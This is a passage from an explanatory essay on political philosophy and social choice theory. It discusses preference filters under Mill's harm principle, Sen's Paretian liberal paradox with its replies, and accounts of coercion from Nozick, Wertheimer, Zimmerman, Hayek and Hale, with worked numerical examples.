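| **Dworkin's filter** | Excludes | Excludes | Counts | Counts |
| **Harsanyi's original filter** | Excludes | Counts | Counts | Counts |
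| **Exclusionary rule** | Excludes | Counts | Excludes | Counts |
| **Filter on harm that is likely to happen** | Counts | Counts | Excludes | Counts |

No two filters exclude the same set of preferences. Dworkin excludes the preference for the playground, which harms nobody, while both he and Harsanyi count the factory owner's preference, which harms others. Both exclude the wish for the fire, Dworkin because it concerns other people and Harsanyi because it is malicious.

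The wish that a rival's house would burn down also shows that "harm" can define more than one filter. The exclusionary rule rejects the wish because a fire would harm the rival, but a filter that excludes preferences only when harm is likely would count it, because nobody will act on it.

Goodin's reasons would exclude the preference for the pipe if the smoker wished he could lose his taste for it. The meddling rule excludes none of the four preferences, because none is about another person's self-regarding conduct.

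### Excluding the gain or weighing the loss

Of the four preferences, the factory owner's is the one where a harm filter is most likely to improve on the other proposals, but even here the sum already includes the bathers' loss. If dumping benefits the owner by 5 and harms the bathers by 8, the town will refuse permission with or without a filter. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart took a similar view of sadism. He thought no pleasure is bad in itself, and that we find sadists repugnant because they invariably do harm, which utilitarians count anyway.

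A harm filter therefore changes the result only when the preference outweighs the harm, as with the man who plays the drums in the evening. If dumping is worth 20 to the owner and the bathers lose 8, dumping comes out ahead until the filter reverses the result. The filter in effect counts the rash twice, first as the bathers' loss and then as the reason for deleting the owner's gain.

The filter also reverses the sum when it protects Williams's minority, and there the reversal is welcome. But the factory owner has nothing against the bathers and would be just as pleased if the waste were harmless, whereas the haters gain only because they despise the people they want to expel. Measuring the harm more carefully would not reveal this difference, so a town that wants to treat the cases differently has to consider motives, as Harsanyi did.

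Another option is to give more weight to serious losses. In another essay in Nino's collection, T. M. Scanlon suggests that equal consideration might mean giving priority to the most urgent interests, even when more people have less urgent ones. Keeping one's home is more urgent than avoiding annoyance, so the ten people would stay, and nobody would have to investigate the haters' motives. Scanlon acknowledges that everything then depends on how one ranks the interests. This approach also gives little protection against petty malice, such as a campaign to leave the minority's festival off the town calendar.

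Harm may be more useful as the standard in Vallentyne's procedure than as a filter on its own. Suppose the factory owner could pay the bathers compensation worth 10.

| | Owner | Bathers | Total | Total without the owner's gain from dumping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dumping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dumping without payment | 20 | −8 | 12 | −8 |
| Dumping with payment | 10 | 2 | 12 | −8 |

The exclusionary rule rejects dumping even with payment, although both sides would prefer that to no dumping, because it excludes the owner's gain of 20 but still counts what he pays. If the town treats gains from harmful conduct as unauthorized and then follows Vallentyne's procedure, it forbids dumping without payment, because that leaves the bathers worse off, and allows dumping with payment. This works for a rash, because money can compensate for it. It helps less with a higher speed limit on the ring road,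 because nobody can compensate the resident who dies.

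## Personal liberty in social choice theory

In Vallentyne's opera example, a filter on malice and meddling left both people worse off. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision, contains a general result of this kind. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that even a very small amount of personal liberty can conflict with the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, the preferred option is better for society.

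### The prude, the lewd reader and one book

Two men, a prude and a lewd reader, have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Either one of them reads it or nobody does. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more.

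| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reader reads |
| Lewd reader | Prude reads | Lewd reader reads | Nobody reads |

Suppose each man has the right to decide whether he himself reads the book. Society's ranking then has to satisfy three requirements:

1. If the prude isn't reading, only the lewd reader's own reading is at stake between "lewd reader reads" and "nobody reads". He wants to read, so "lewd reader reads" is better than "nobody reads".
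2. If the lewd reader isn't reading, only the prude's own reading is at stake between "nobody reads" and "prude reads". He doesn't want to read, so "nobody reads" is better than "prude reads".
3. Both men prefer "prude reads" to "lewd reader reads", so by the Pareto principle it is better.

The resulting ranking is circular. The prude reading the book is better than the lewd reader reading it, which is better than nobody reading it, which is better than the prude reading it. Whichever option society chooses, another option is better under one of the three requirements.

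Sen's theorem generalises the example. Suppose at least two people each have one pair of options that they alone decide, such as whether to sleep on their back or their belly. No method of ranking that accepts every possible set of preferences can respect both those rights and the Pareto principle without sometimes producing a cycle. Sen's condition of liberty restricts which preferences count, by settling whose preference decides a pair of options, and makes no reference to force.

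A weighted sum ranks outcomes by numerical totals, so it cannot produce a cycle and must break one of the three requirements instead. Suppose the prude would lose 2 if he read the book and 6 if the lewd reader read it. The lewd reader would gain 4 if he read it himself and 6 if the prude read it.

| | Prude | Lewd reader | Total | Total, counting only each man's own reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
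| Nobody reads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prude reads | −2 | 6 | 4 | −2 |
| Lewd reader reads | −6 | 4 | −2 | 4 |

Summing all of both men's preferences gives the book to the prude, which violates his right not to read it. The meddling rule, which ignores what each man wants the other to do, gives the book to the lewd reader. This respects both men's rights but violates the Pareto principle, since both would rather the prude read it. Chang draws the same conclusion about any measure of welfare that counts only people's preferences about their own lives.

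Discounting preferences about the other man's reading has the same problem as excluding them. If these preferences have a weight of *w*, the sum is 6*w* − 2 when the prude reads the book and 4 − 6*w* when the lewd man reads it. At any weight below one half, the sum is still higher when the lewd man reads it, although both men would prefer that the prude did.

Not every set of liberties leads to a conflict. Curello and Sinander (2020), in *The preference lattice*, study constraints under which society may rank one option above another only if every individual consents, and identify exactly which patterns of these constraints are compatible with a version of the Pareto principle. The condition is demanding, but some natural constraints meet it.

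### Preferences that people do not want to count

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, though he granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer. He also suggested that a person may hold a preference without wanting it to count.

Suppose the lewd reader would love to see the prude squirm, but believes that what the prude reads is none of his business. He asks society to count his wish to read the book and to ignore his wish that the prude read it. Only the prude's preference for "prude reads" over "lewd reader reads" then counts, so the third requirement no longer applies. The remaining requirements rank the lewd reader reading the book first, nobody reading it second and the prude reading it last.

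According to Chang, Sen showed that one person who always respects other people's rights in this way is enough to prevent the conflict. Chang adds that it need not be the same person every time, as long as someone objects to the illiberal option in each decision.

This solution has an advantage over a preference filter, because nobody overrules the person whose preference isn't counted. But it depends on self-restraint, and the neighbours who wanted to stop someone reading at home were not going to withdraw their objection. Sen also allowed that an outsider might decide not to count part of a person's preferences, but the outsider is then applying a filter and can again choose an option that everyone likes less than another.

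### Rights that people can trade

Chang defends a solution by the philosopher Allan Gibbard that lets people waive their rights. The prude agrees to read the book, the lewd reader agrees not to, and both get an outcome they prefer. On this view, Sen misunderstood the purpose of liberal rights. The political theorist Brian Barry held that liberalism protects a person's sphere against unwanted interference, "not against use in trading with others".

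Sen objected that the lewd reader could not make sure the prude read the book once he had it. Chang regards this as a practical problem that does not show the trade would be bad if it took place. But the problem matters to anyone who cares about coercion, since enforcing the trade would mean forcing the prude to keep reading if he changed his mind. Mill did not think people could trade away every liberty, and he agreed that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery.

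Sen also complained that under Gibbard's scheme, people's preferences about their own lives always give way to their preferences about other people's. Chang answers that each man has chosen this priority for himself. The prude cares more about what the lewd reader reads than about what he himself reads, and a liberal should not tell him his priorities are wrong.

The two men might also refuse to trade because they believe in minding their own business. Chang says that they then do not both prefer the trade, all things considered, so the Pareto principle no longer recommends it. Sen had argued that both might still be happier with the trade, even though they would not choose it. Chang is right if a preference is whatever someone would choose. If it is whatever would make someone happier, the conflict remains, but the Pareto principle then recommends giving people happiness they have turned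 down, and it is hard to see why a liberal should follow it.

Another drawback of tradable rights is that the ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is possible. Suppose the book is in a language that the lewd reader cannot read. The prude then gains nothing by giving up his right not to read the book, so "nobody reads" ranks above "prude reads". If the lewd reader can read the language, the prude will waive that right to keep him from reading the book, and "prude reads" moves above "nobody reads". Chang (2000), in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian*, accepts this as a consequence of taking tradable rights seriously. It is a reasonable account of how people bargain, but it means that the prude reads a book he hates because the lewd reader can credibly threaten to read it himself.

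### Rights as limits on the options

The philosopher Robert Nozick, whom Chang quotes, thought that rights have no place in the ranking. When people exercise their rights, they fix some features of the world, and society may use a ranking to choose among the possibilities that remain. The prude decides not to read, which removes "prude reads". The lewd reader decides to read, which removes "nobody reads". Only one option remains, so society has nothing to rank, a possibility Nozick acknowledged when he added "if there are any choices left to make!"

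Later theorists developed this view with game forms. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome of every combination of actions, without saying what anyone prefers. A right is then a set of actions from which a person may freely choose. In the example, each man may read the book or leave it alone, and if both want to read it, they take turns. With the earlier numbers, the prude's result comes first in each cell:

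| | Lewd reader does not read | Lewd reader reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Prude does not read** | 0, 0 | −6, 4 |
| **Prude reads** | −2, 6 | −8, 10 |

The prude is better off by 2 if he does not read, and the lewd reader is better off by 4 if he reads, whatever the other does. So the prude does not read and the lewd reader does, which leaves them at −6 and 4 respectively, although both would prefer −2 and 6. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

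Nozick's view and the meddling rule lead to the same outcome here, and both violate the Pareto principle. The meddling rule leaves some preferences out of a sum, while Nozick forbids society to decide the matter by a sum. His view therefore restricts coercion, as Mill's principle does. It also treats the library as Mill's principle does. Nobody has a right to have the library buy a particular book, so rights rule out none of its options, and Nozick's argument gives the library no reason to ignore the neighbours' dislike.

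Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2022), in *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games*, use the harm principle to limit what players may do. Players start from some outcome, the reference point, and take turns to move away from it. A player may not settle on an outcome that leaves someone else worse off than at the reference point. In their prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if they cooperate and 2 each if neither does. A player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Starting from 2 each, neither may settle on the outcome that leaves the other with 1, so players who think ahead reach 3 each. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail prove that the result is Pareto efficient from any reference point, meaning that no other outcome would make somebody better off without making anyone worse off.

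This no-harm principle limits what individuals may do to one another, so it restricts neither coercion by society nor which preferences count. It is also stricter than Mill's, because harm in these games is any loss of utility, including psychological loss. If the reference point is that nobody reads *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, the lewd reader is not allowed to settle on reading it, because the prude would lose 6 units of utility. Mill's principle protects this kind of reading. The choice of reference point also matters, as the choice of baseline did for the library. If the lewd reader is already reading the book, the two men may move to the outcome in which the prude reads it instead, since both gain.

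### Does every filter sometimes hurt everyone?

Kaplow and Shavell, who gave the example of the two opera singers, extended the conflict from personal rights to every standard that gives weight to something other than individuals' utility. They call these standards notions of fairness and argue that each will sometimes make everyone worse off. Their claim covers preference filters, because a filter gives some satisfactions less weight than the people who enjoy them do.

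Kaplow and Shavell (2000), in *Notions of Fairness Versus the Pareto Principle*, explain the proof with three legal systems:

- In Fair, wrongdoers must compensate their victims.
- In Unfair, wrongdoers pay fines and public insurance covers the victims, so that everyone is exactly as well off as in Fair.
- Unfair-II is the same as Unfair, except that it costs slightly less to run and everyone receives an extra penny.

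Someone who cares about compensation for its own sake must rank Fair above Unfair. If this concern has any real weight, an extra penny for each person cannot outweigh it, so Fair must also rank above Unfair-II. But everyone is better off in Unfair-II than in Fair.

They also make a simpler argument for cases in which everyone is in the same position, such as drivers who are all equally likely to cause an accident or suffer one. If total welfare is lower under a fair rule than under another rule, every driver is worse off under the fair rule, because each has an equal share of the total.

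Chang answers that a theory of fairness can include the Pareto principle and put it first. On his proposal, everyone has a right to the fairest option, but they may waive that right together if they all prefer something else. Everyone in Fair would give up compensation for the extra penny, so Unfair-II ranks higher. For the two readers, Chang first counts only what each man wants to read himself, which selects the lewd reader. But both men would rather the prude read, so that option moves to the top. The final ranking has no cycle, with the prude reading first, the lewd reader reading second and nobody reading last.

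Kaplow and Shavell object that Chang's theory takes fairness less seriously than it appears to, because a billionth of a cent for each person would justify any system, however unfair. Chang replies that the money justifies the system only when everyone accepts it. If even one person would lose by the change, however little, fairness applies again. A penny can therefore determine whether fairness matters at all. Chang accepts this jump because someone who loses even a penny may be losing it to satisfy other people's prejudices, which is not true of someone who gains one.

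Kaplow and Shavell seem right that a filter with fixed weights cannot avoid the problem, as the two readers show. But Chang seems right that a filter need not have fixed weights, though he had to give up two of their assumptions: continuity, which rules out jumps of this kind, and independence, which prevents the order of two options from depending on a third.

The dispute may matter less for a large town than in the example of two men and a book. In his reply, Chang points out that information is costly to gather and analyse, so in practice his theory would almost certainly recommend the same choices as the unmodified standard of fairness. A town of 20,000 could set aside the theory's filter on preferences only after finding out that every resident preferred the result.

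### Two axioms named after Mill's ideas

The economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani tried to express Mill's idea through axioms that refer only to how well off each person is, without saying which choices belong to whom. *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle* (Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani, 2014) describes the first axiom, the Principle of Non-Interference.

Suppose society ranks one option above another, and then one person's welfare rises in both options, or falls in both, while everyone else's stays the same. If that person is still better off in the option that society preferred, society may not rank the other option higher, though it may become indifferent between them.

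The same three economists illustrate the idea in an article for the LSE. Society has chosen a flat tax over a progressive one, and then you break your leg. Nobody else is affected, and you still prefer the flat tax. In their view, switching to the progressive tax now would be a kind of punishment.

A utilitarian might well switch from the flat tax to the progressive tax after the accident. Suppose your welfare is 10 and your neighbour's is 2 under the flat tax, while under the progressive tax yours would be 4 and your neighbour's 7. The flat tax gives the higher total, 12 to 11. The accident would lower your welfare by 5 under the flat tax but only by 1 under the progressive tax, which pays for a hospital. You still prefer the flat tax, by 5 to 3, but the progressive tax now gives the higher total, 10 to 7.

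Mariotti and Veneziani proved that in a society with a finite number of people, the only social welfare orderings that satisfy both Non-Interference and Weak Pareto are dictatorial. Weak Pareto requires society to prefer an option that makes everyone better off. An ordering is dictatorial if society always prefers whatever is better for one particular person.

It is easier to see how the axiom causes trouble if we also assume that names do not matter, so that 5 for Dora and 3 for Evan is as good as 3 for Dora and 5 for Evan. Suppose society must compare two options:

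| | Dora | Evan |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 9 | 2 |
| Option B | 4 | 5 |

Suppose society prefers A, and Dora's welfare then falls to 4 in A and 3 in B. She is still better off in A, so society may not switch to preferring B. But the two welfare levels are now 4 and 2 in A, and 5 and 3 in B. Since it does not matter who has which level, B must be better.

Suppose society prefers B, and Evan's welfare then rises to 7 in A and 8 in B. He is still better off in B, so society may not switch to A. But the two people's welfare levels are now 9 and 7 in A, and 8 and 4 in B, so A must be better. Ranking the original options as equal does not avoid the contradiction, because a slight improvement for both people in one option would break the tie, and the same argument would apply. A dictatorship avoids the contradiction only because its ranking depends on which person has which welfare level.

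Lombardi and colleagues keep the half of the axiom that deals with losses and call it the Weak Harm Principle. If society prefers one option to another, and one person then loses welfare in both while nobody else is affected, society may not reverse its preference if that person prefers the first option. In the example, society may not prefer A, but it may prefer B, the more equal option.

They state two theorems about societies with a finite number of people:

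- A social welfare relation is the leximin ordering if and only if it satisfies Anonymity, Strong Pareto, Completeness and the Weak Harm Principle.
- A social welfare relation is the maximin ordering if and only if it satisfies Anonymity, Weak Pareto, Completeness, Continuity and the Weak Harm Principle.

Maximin ranks options by the welfare of the worst-off person alone. Leximin does the same, but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Anonymity means the ranking does not depend on people's names, and Completeness means society can compare any two options. Strong Pareto requires society to prefer an option that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Continuity prevents tiny changes in welfare from abruptly reversing a ranking. Mariotti and Veneziani had already derived leximin from a stronger axiom, which they called the Harm Principle.

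Keeping the half of Non-Interference that deals with gains has the opposite effect. *Treading a fine line* (Lombardi and Veneziani, 2012) uses this half to derive leximax rankings, which give priority to the best-off person, for societies that last forever. In the example, the argument about Evan's gain likewise rules out B and leaves A.

The economists conclude in their LSE article that classical liberals who accept unanimity and fairness must either embrace redistribution or rethink the role they give to Mill's principle. That conclusion holds for their axiom but not for Mill's principle. The broken leg affects only you, but the choice between two taxes affects everyone, and Mill's principle gives no one a veto over conduct that affects other people's interests. The axiom also does not mention acts, force or harm to others, and the only harm it covers is the bad luck of the person it protects.

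Non-Interference and the Weak Harm Principle restrict how a ranking may respond when someone's welfare changes, regardless of what that person wants or why. They don't restrict coercion or determine which preferences count. Leximin ignores most people in most comparisons, but only because they are not the worst off. The Weak Harm Principle is not egalitarian by itself. Lombardi and colleagues point out that it is compatible with dictatorships and with ranking by the number of people who reach a decent standard of living. The concern for the worst off appears only when they combine the principle with the other axioms, in large part because of Anonymity.

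### Changes that nobody's interests forbid

Green (2019), in *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity*, stays closer to Mill by separating what people prefer from what is in their interests. He compares two ways in which one state of affairs can improve on another:

- A state is a unanimous successor of another if nobody prefers the old state and at least one person strictly prefers the new one.
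- A state is a liberal successor of another if the same is true within some group, and the new state serves the interests of everyone outside the group at least as well as the old one.

Every unanimous successor is also a liberal successor, because the group can include everyone, but a liberal successor need not be unanimous. If a man starts reading at home and his neighbours merely dislike it, the new state is a liberal successor but not a unanimous one. Green's liberal relation limits which preferences count, since the preferences of people outside the group have no weight unless the change harms their interests. Preferences for the change still count, because people who support it can join the group.

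Green constructs a case with four people in which the two relations do not overlap at all. Suppose the four share a house and must set the heating. Two of them like it warm, though a cool house would be better for them, and the other two like it cool, though a warm house would be better for them. Turning the heating up pleases the first pair and serves the interests of the second, and turning it down does the reverse. Every change, including the change back, is therefore a liberal successor, and none is a unanimous successor.

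Green's main theorem is that, under certain conditions, the two relations are identical. The most important conditions tie people's preferences to their own and other people's interests. Green also assumes that people are not paternalistic, meaning that a person accepts a change if it does not damage their interests and everyone else accepts it. When only one person is outside the group, the theorem follows at once, because the outsider has to agree with the group and the change becomes unanimous. With more outsiders, the theorem requires further assumptions, including that people's interests can vary independently.

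Green's conditions exclude the people who make Mill's principle necessary, such as a neighbour who objects to harmless reading that everyone else accepts. The theorem therefore shows that Mill's principle and the Pareto principle agree in a society without such people, which would have little need to filter preferences. Green recognises that the two principles can diverge where his assumptions are implausible.

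Busybodies return in Sen's example of the two readers. Suppose neither man's interests depend on what the other reads. The change from "nobody reads" to "lewd reader reads" is a liberal successor, because the lewd reader wants it and it does not damage the prude's interests. The change from "lewd reader reads" to "prude reads" is also one, because both men want it. So is the change from "prude reads" back to "nobody reads", because the prude wants it and it does not damage the lewd reader's interests. Read as a ranking, these changes form Sen's cycle again, so a town cannot use them to choose an option. They are still consistent as a list of changes that people are free to make, because being free to make a change does not mean that the result is better for society.

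## When refusing to serve someone is coercion

When the library declined to buy a book, it seemed obvious that it had coerced nobody, because the reader could still get a copy elsewhere. It would be less obvious if the library owned every copy in the country, or if it refused to lend the reader anything until they gave up such books at home. Declining means withholding requested help while leaving the person free to act without it, but some refusals leave people much less free than that.

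### Natural penalties and punishments

Mill accepted that people may avoid a drunkard, or do favours for others instead, even if this makes his life much worse. His condition was that these penalties be "spontaneous consequences of the faults themselves" and not "purposely inflicted" as a punishment. If a host doesn't invite a drinker because he finds him tedious, the drinker suffers a natural penalty. Leaving him out to teach him a lesson would be a punishment, even though he misses the same dinner.

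Mill added some restrictions. We may avoid a man, but we may not "parade the avoidance", presumably because the display is meant to hurt. If he is ruining only his own life, the worst we may do is leave him to himself. And if he has treated his neighbours especially well, he has a claim to their help despite his private failings.

The purpose of a refusal is harder to judge when many people refuse at once. Suppose a carpenter lives in a village with twelve other households and needs work from four of them to make a living. He stops going to church. Seven households dislike this, and each decides on its own to hire somebody else, so five remain and he gets by. Now suppose the seven persuade the other five to agree that nobody will hire him until he returns to church. He then has no work, although five of the households do not mind what he does on Sundays. The agreement is meant to change his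 conduct, and it also takes away the customers he could have turned to.

Mill would surely have condemned the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* quotes a passage in which he wrote that public opinion is as effective as law against anyone who depends on other people's good will, and that men might as well be in prison as "excluded from the means of earning their bread". But this passage concerns the effect on the victim and does not mention any agreement. If all twelve households happened to dislike unbelievers and each decided separately not to hire the carpenter, he would be just as poor, yet by the test of purpose his poverty would be a natural penalty.

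One solution is to take literally Mill's remark that a person should suffer only the inconveniences "strictly inseparable" from other people's bad opinion of him. Disliking the carpenter makes his company unpleasant but does not make his tables any worse, so he would have to accept losing invitations but not customers. However, people can also lend a ladder to someone they dislike, and Mill lets them prefer others in such favours, so he cannot have applied the phrase this strictly.

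On his view, an organised refusal is not always wrong. If a miller cheats his customers by giving short weight, he injures their interests, so the villagers may agree to take their grain elsewhere until he buys honest scales. They are coercing him, but the harm principle permits it.

A villager may, as Mill allowed, warn a farmer that the carpenter is an unbeliever and leave the farmer to decide whether to hire him. If she adds that she will stop buying eggs from anyone who hires the carpenter, she is making a threat, and most modern accounts of coercion focus on threats.

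### Threats, warnings and the baseline

Robert Nozick set the terms of the modern debate in an article called "Coercion" (1969). In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the villager coerces the farmer if and only if six conditions hold:

1. She aims to keep him from hiring the carpenter.
2. She communicates a claim to him.
3. The claim indicates that if he hires the carpenter, she will do something that makes hiring him less desirable than not hiring him.
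4. The farmer finds the claim credible.
5. He does not hire the carpenter.
6. Part of his reason is to make it less likely that she will do what she announced.

A household that quietly stops hiring the carpenter does not meet the second condition, so it coerces nobody. If the farmer ignores the villager and hires the carpenter anyway, the fifth condition is not met, so the villager has not coerced the farmer either. Most writers accept this result, but others, including Grant Lamond, treat coercion as something the coercer does, whether or not it works. Their view suits the harm principle better, because a state that fined people for heresy would violate the principle even if every heretic paid the fine and went on preaching.

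Nozick also separated threats from warnings. *Coercion* (2026), a course handout on his article, explains the difference with an employer who says he will close his factory if the workers vote for a union. He is threatening them if he would rather stay open but commits himself to closing to deter them, and warning them if he would prefer to close and says so only to inform them. The disputed case is an employer who would close anyway but announces it to sway the vote.

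This resembles the distinction between a punishment and a natural penalty. Mill thought we do a man a service by warning him that his conduct will make us think less of him. A household that would avoid the carpenter anyway can give him this warning without threatening him.

Threats and offers can use the same words. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, either a robber or a drug company could propose "Your money or your life". If you refuse, the robber will leave you worse off, while the company will only leave you as ill as you were. We therefore need a baseline to tell a threat from an offer, as we did when asking whether the library's refusal harmed the reader. Nozick's baseline was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which could mean what usually happens or what ought to happen.

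Nozick saw the ambiguity and illustrated it with a slave owner who beats a slave every day for no reason. One day the owner says he will skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick proposed using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave prefers the one without beatings, so the owner is threatening him.

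The political scientist Alan Wertheimer used only the moral baseline in *Coercion* (1987). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a proposal must pass two tests to be coercive. The person making it must intend to leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be if she refuses, usually by violating her rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice but to give in. Having no reasonable choice is not enough by itself. Wertheimer points out in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research* (2012) that a patient may agree to surgery because she will otherwise die, but we do not say that anyone has coerced her.

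### A shopkeeper, a doctor and a coal merchant

Suppose a shopkeeper refuses to sell a lamp to a customer because he dislikes her. He normally sells to everyone, so she is worse off than she expected to be. If he owes nobody a sale, she is no worse off than she ought to be. He does not coerce her on either baseline, because he is not trying to make her do anything. If he refuses her because of her religion, and the law forbids shops to do this, he wrongs her but does not coerce her, because he still makes no demand.

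Now suppose he will sell her the lamp only if she takes off a badge that supports his rival for mayor. How much pressure this puts on her depends on where else she can buy a lamp. Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, proposes that a demand to do A, backed by a consequence T, is coercive only if

u(A and not T) − u(not A and T) ≥ n

Here *u* is how good an outcome is for the person, and *n* is a threshold that Zimmerman thinks nobody can fix precisely. Suppose taking off the badge makes the customer worse off by 1. If another shop next door sells the same lamp, refusing makes her worse off by 2 because of the extra trouble, so the difference is −1 − (−2) = 1. If the nearest other shop is a day's journey away, refusing makes her worse off by 40, and the difference is 39. The first difference is probably too small for coercion, but the second might be large enough.

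A doctor differs from the shopkeeper because he owes his patients treatment. Wertheimer gives the example of a doctor who threatens to abandon a patient unless she joins a research study. This is a threat compared with both what normally happens and what she has a right to, the moral baseline. If the doctor has always abandoned patients who refused, his proposal would be an offer compared with what normally happens. That seems wrong, since a long habit of mistreating patients should not excuse him. Psychiatry has adopted the moral baseline too. Khalid and Brendel (2024), in *Coercion, Power Relations, and the Expectations Patients Bring to Mental Health Treatment*, describe an account on which clinicians exert coercive pressure if they threaten to leave patients who don't comply worse off than that baseline.

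If the doctor walks out without demanding anything, he may harm the patient more than the threat would have, but he isn't controlling what she does. Society can still punish him for the harm. Mill thought even "selfish abstinence" from defending others against injury deserved moral condemnation.

The baselines also give different answers when a supplier says "do this or I stop serving you". In Nozick's example, a drug supplier who usually charges an addict $20 for a dose now also demands that the addict perform a disagreeable task. Nozick called this a threat because the addict would rather keep the usual arrangement than go without the drug. The course handout *Coercion* suggests instead that the supplier has only changed his terms, like a baker who raises the price of bread.

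The dispute is easier to judge if the goods are legal. Suppose a coal merchant has supplied a widow every winter and now says he will stop unless she votes for his brother. He has no contract to keep supplying her, so on the moral baseline his proposal is an offer, though most people would call it a threat.

| Proposal | Compared with what normally happens | Compared with what others owe the person |
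|---|---|---|
| "Take off that badge or I won't sell you a lamp" | Threat | Offer |
| "Join my study or I'll stop treating you" | Threat | Threat |
| The same words from a doctor who has always abandoned patients who refuse | Offer | Threat |
| "Vote for my brother or I'll stop your coal" | Threat | Offer |

Some defenders of moral accounts have an answer to the coal merchant example. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that, on their view, a person can coerce by improperly tying a permissible act to a demand. A blackmailer may be entitled to report a crime to the police, but not to threaten to report it to make the criminal join a clinical trial. The merchant may likewise be free to stop delivering coal, but not to threaten to stop to control someone's vote.

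This answer does not cover every case. Zimmerman borrows from Daniel Lyons the example of a donor who has given money to a college for years and threatens to stop unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing, and his demand is just and obviously connected to the college's work. Zimmerman still considers the threat coercive, and if he is right, people can coerce without wronging anyone.

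The harm principle also requires that some justified threats count as coercion, because otherwise it would have no coercion to permit. A police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" is coercing someone, and rightly. The less demanding moral accounts that Kiener describes allow for this. On these accounts, coercion depends on whether the threatened act is of a kind that normally wrongs people. Shooting someone normally does, so the officer's threat is coercive even though carrying it out might be justified.

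### The only spring in the desert

The coal merchant's threat would worry the widow much less if three other merchants delivered to her street. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), the economist Friedrich Hayek treated the buyer's alternatives as the main question about sellers. He held that coercion occurs when "one man's actions are made to serve another man's will" for the other man's purposes. In his view, the terms on which people sell their services are not normally coercive. According to a passage quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, they can be coercive only if the service is "crucial to my existence or the preservation of what I most value". A famous artist who charges a very high fee for a portrait is therefore not coercing anyone.

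Hayek's exception was the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle nearby because they expect to buy water at a reasonable price. In the fuller version that Murray Rothbard discusses in Mises Daily, their other sources of water then dry up, and they must do whatever the owner demands or die. Hayek called this "a clear case of coercion".

Hayek thought the owner coerced the settlers even though he did not cause the drought. Zimmerman, who thinks that offers as well as threats can coerce, would disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his example of an employer who offers a destitute man on an island barely enough to live on. The offer is coercive if the employer has prevented the man from leaving by stopping anyone from building boats. If the employer has done nothing to keep him there, the offer may be exploitative but not coercive. By this test, the owner of the spring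 coerces the settlers if he filled in their wells, but not if the wells dried up naturally.

Feinberg's view was closer to Hayek's. He thought that a millionaire coerces a poor woman if he offers to pay for her child's life-saving treatment on the condition that she sleep with him, even though he did not make the child ill. The cause of someone's dependence matters when we ask who should remedy it, but it seems less important when we ask whether another person is using that dependence to control her, and the harm principle is about control.

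In *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, Hamowy raises three objections to the spring example. First, it is unclear what counts as crucial. A man who values his social standing above almost everything might be invited to a party that requires formal dress while his only dinner jacket is at the cleaners. On Hayek's wording, the host seems to be coercing him. One solution is to replace what a person most values with an objective list of needs, as the philosopher Serena Olsaretti does in her account of coercion. The list would include water but not parties.

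Second, Hamowy asks whether the owner's terms become coercive at one dollar a gallon, ten or a thousand. Hayek could not appeal to the competitive price, because the spring has no competitors. This is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to regulate the price, but some demands are coercive however cheap the water is. An owner who charges a penny a gallon and also requires every settler to vote for him is controlling their votes.

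In the third objection, the owner believes his spring is sacred and refuses to sell the water at all. He doesn't force the settlers to do anything, so his refusal isn't coercion under Hayek's definition, although they are worse off than if he had charged them a thousand dollars. Hamowy thinks this counts against a theory that defines freedom as the absence of coercion. Hayek replied in *Freedom and Coercion* that this definition was not his main thesis, and that he was concerned with reducing coercion as far as possible. The example seems to show only that people can do worse things to one another than coerce them. The broad version of the harm principle lets society compel people to save lives, so society could make the owner share his water without first showing that he had coerced anyone.

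### Whether every owner coerces

Hayek regarded the spring as a rare exception. Decades earlier, the legal scholar Robert Hale had argued that people without property are always in a similar position. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Hale (1923) began with property law, which forbids everyone except the owner to use a thing, even peacefully, and lets the owner lift the ban on his own terms. Someone who buys a bag of peanuts for five cents is paying the owner to lift that ban.

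The argument becomes more serious when applied to wages. A man without money has to eat, but the law forbids him to take other people's food. In a settled country, other people also own the land he would need to grow his own and the machinery he would need to make goods to sell. He must work on some owner's terms or starve, so Hale concluded that property law coerces him into working for wages. Workers coerce their employers in return by threatening to leave, and customers do so by withholding their money. Hale thought that nearly all incomes result from private coercion, but he insisted that calling something coercive does not condemn it.

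He also objected to defining coercion by what people owe one another. If coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, we have to decide that a threat is wrong before we can call it coercive, so we cannot condemn it for being coercive. The objection is sound, and it applies to the coal merchant. Anyone who calls his proposal coercive because it improperly ties coal to a vote has already judged it improper, so calling it coercive adds no further reason to object.

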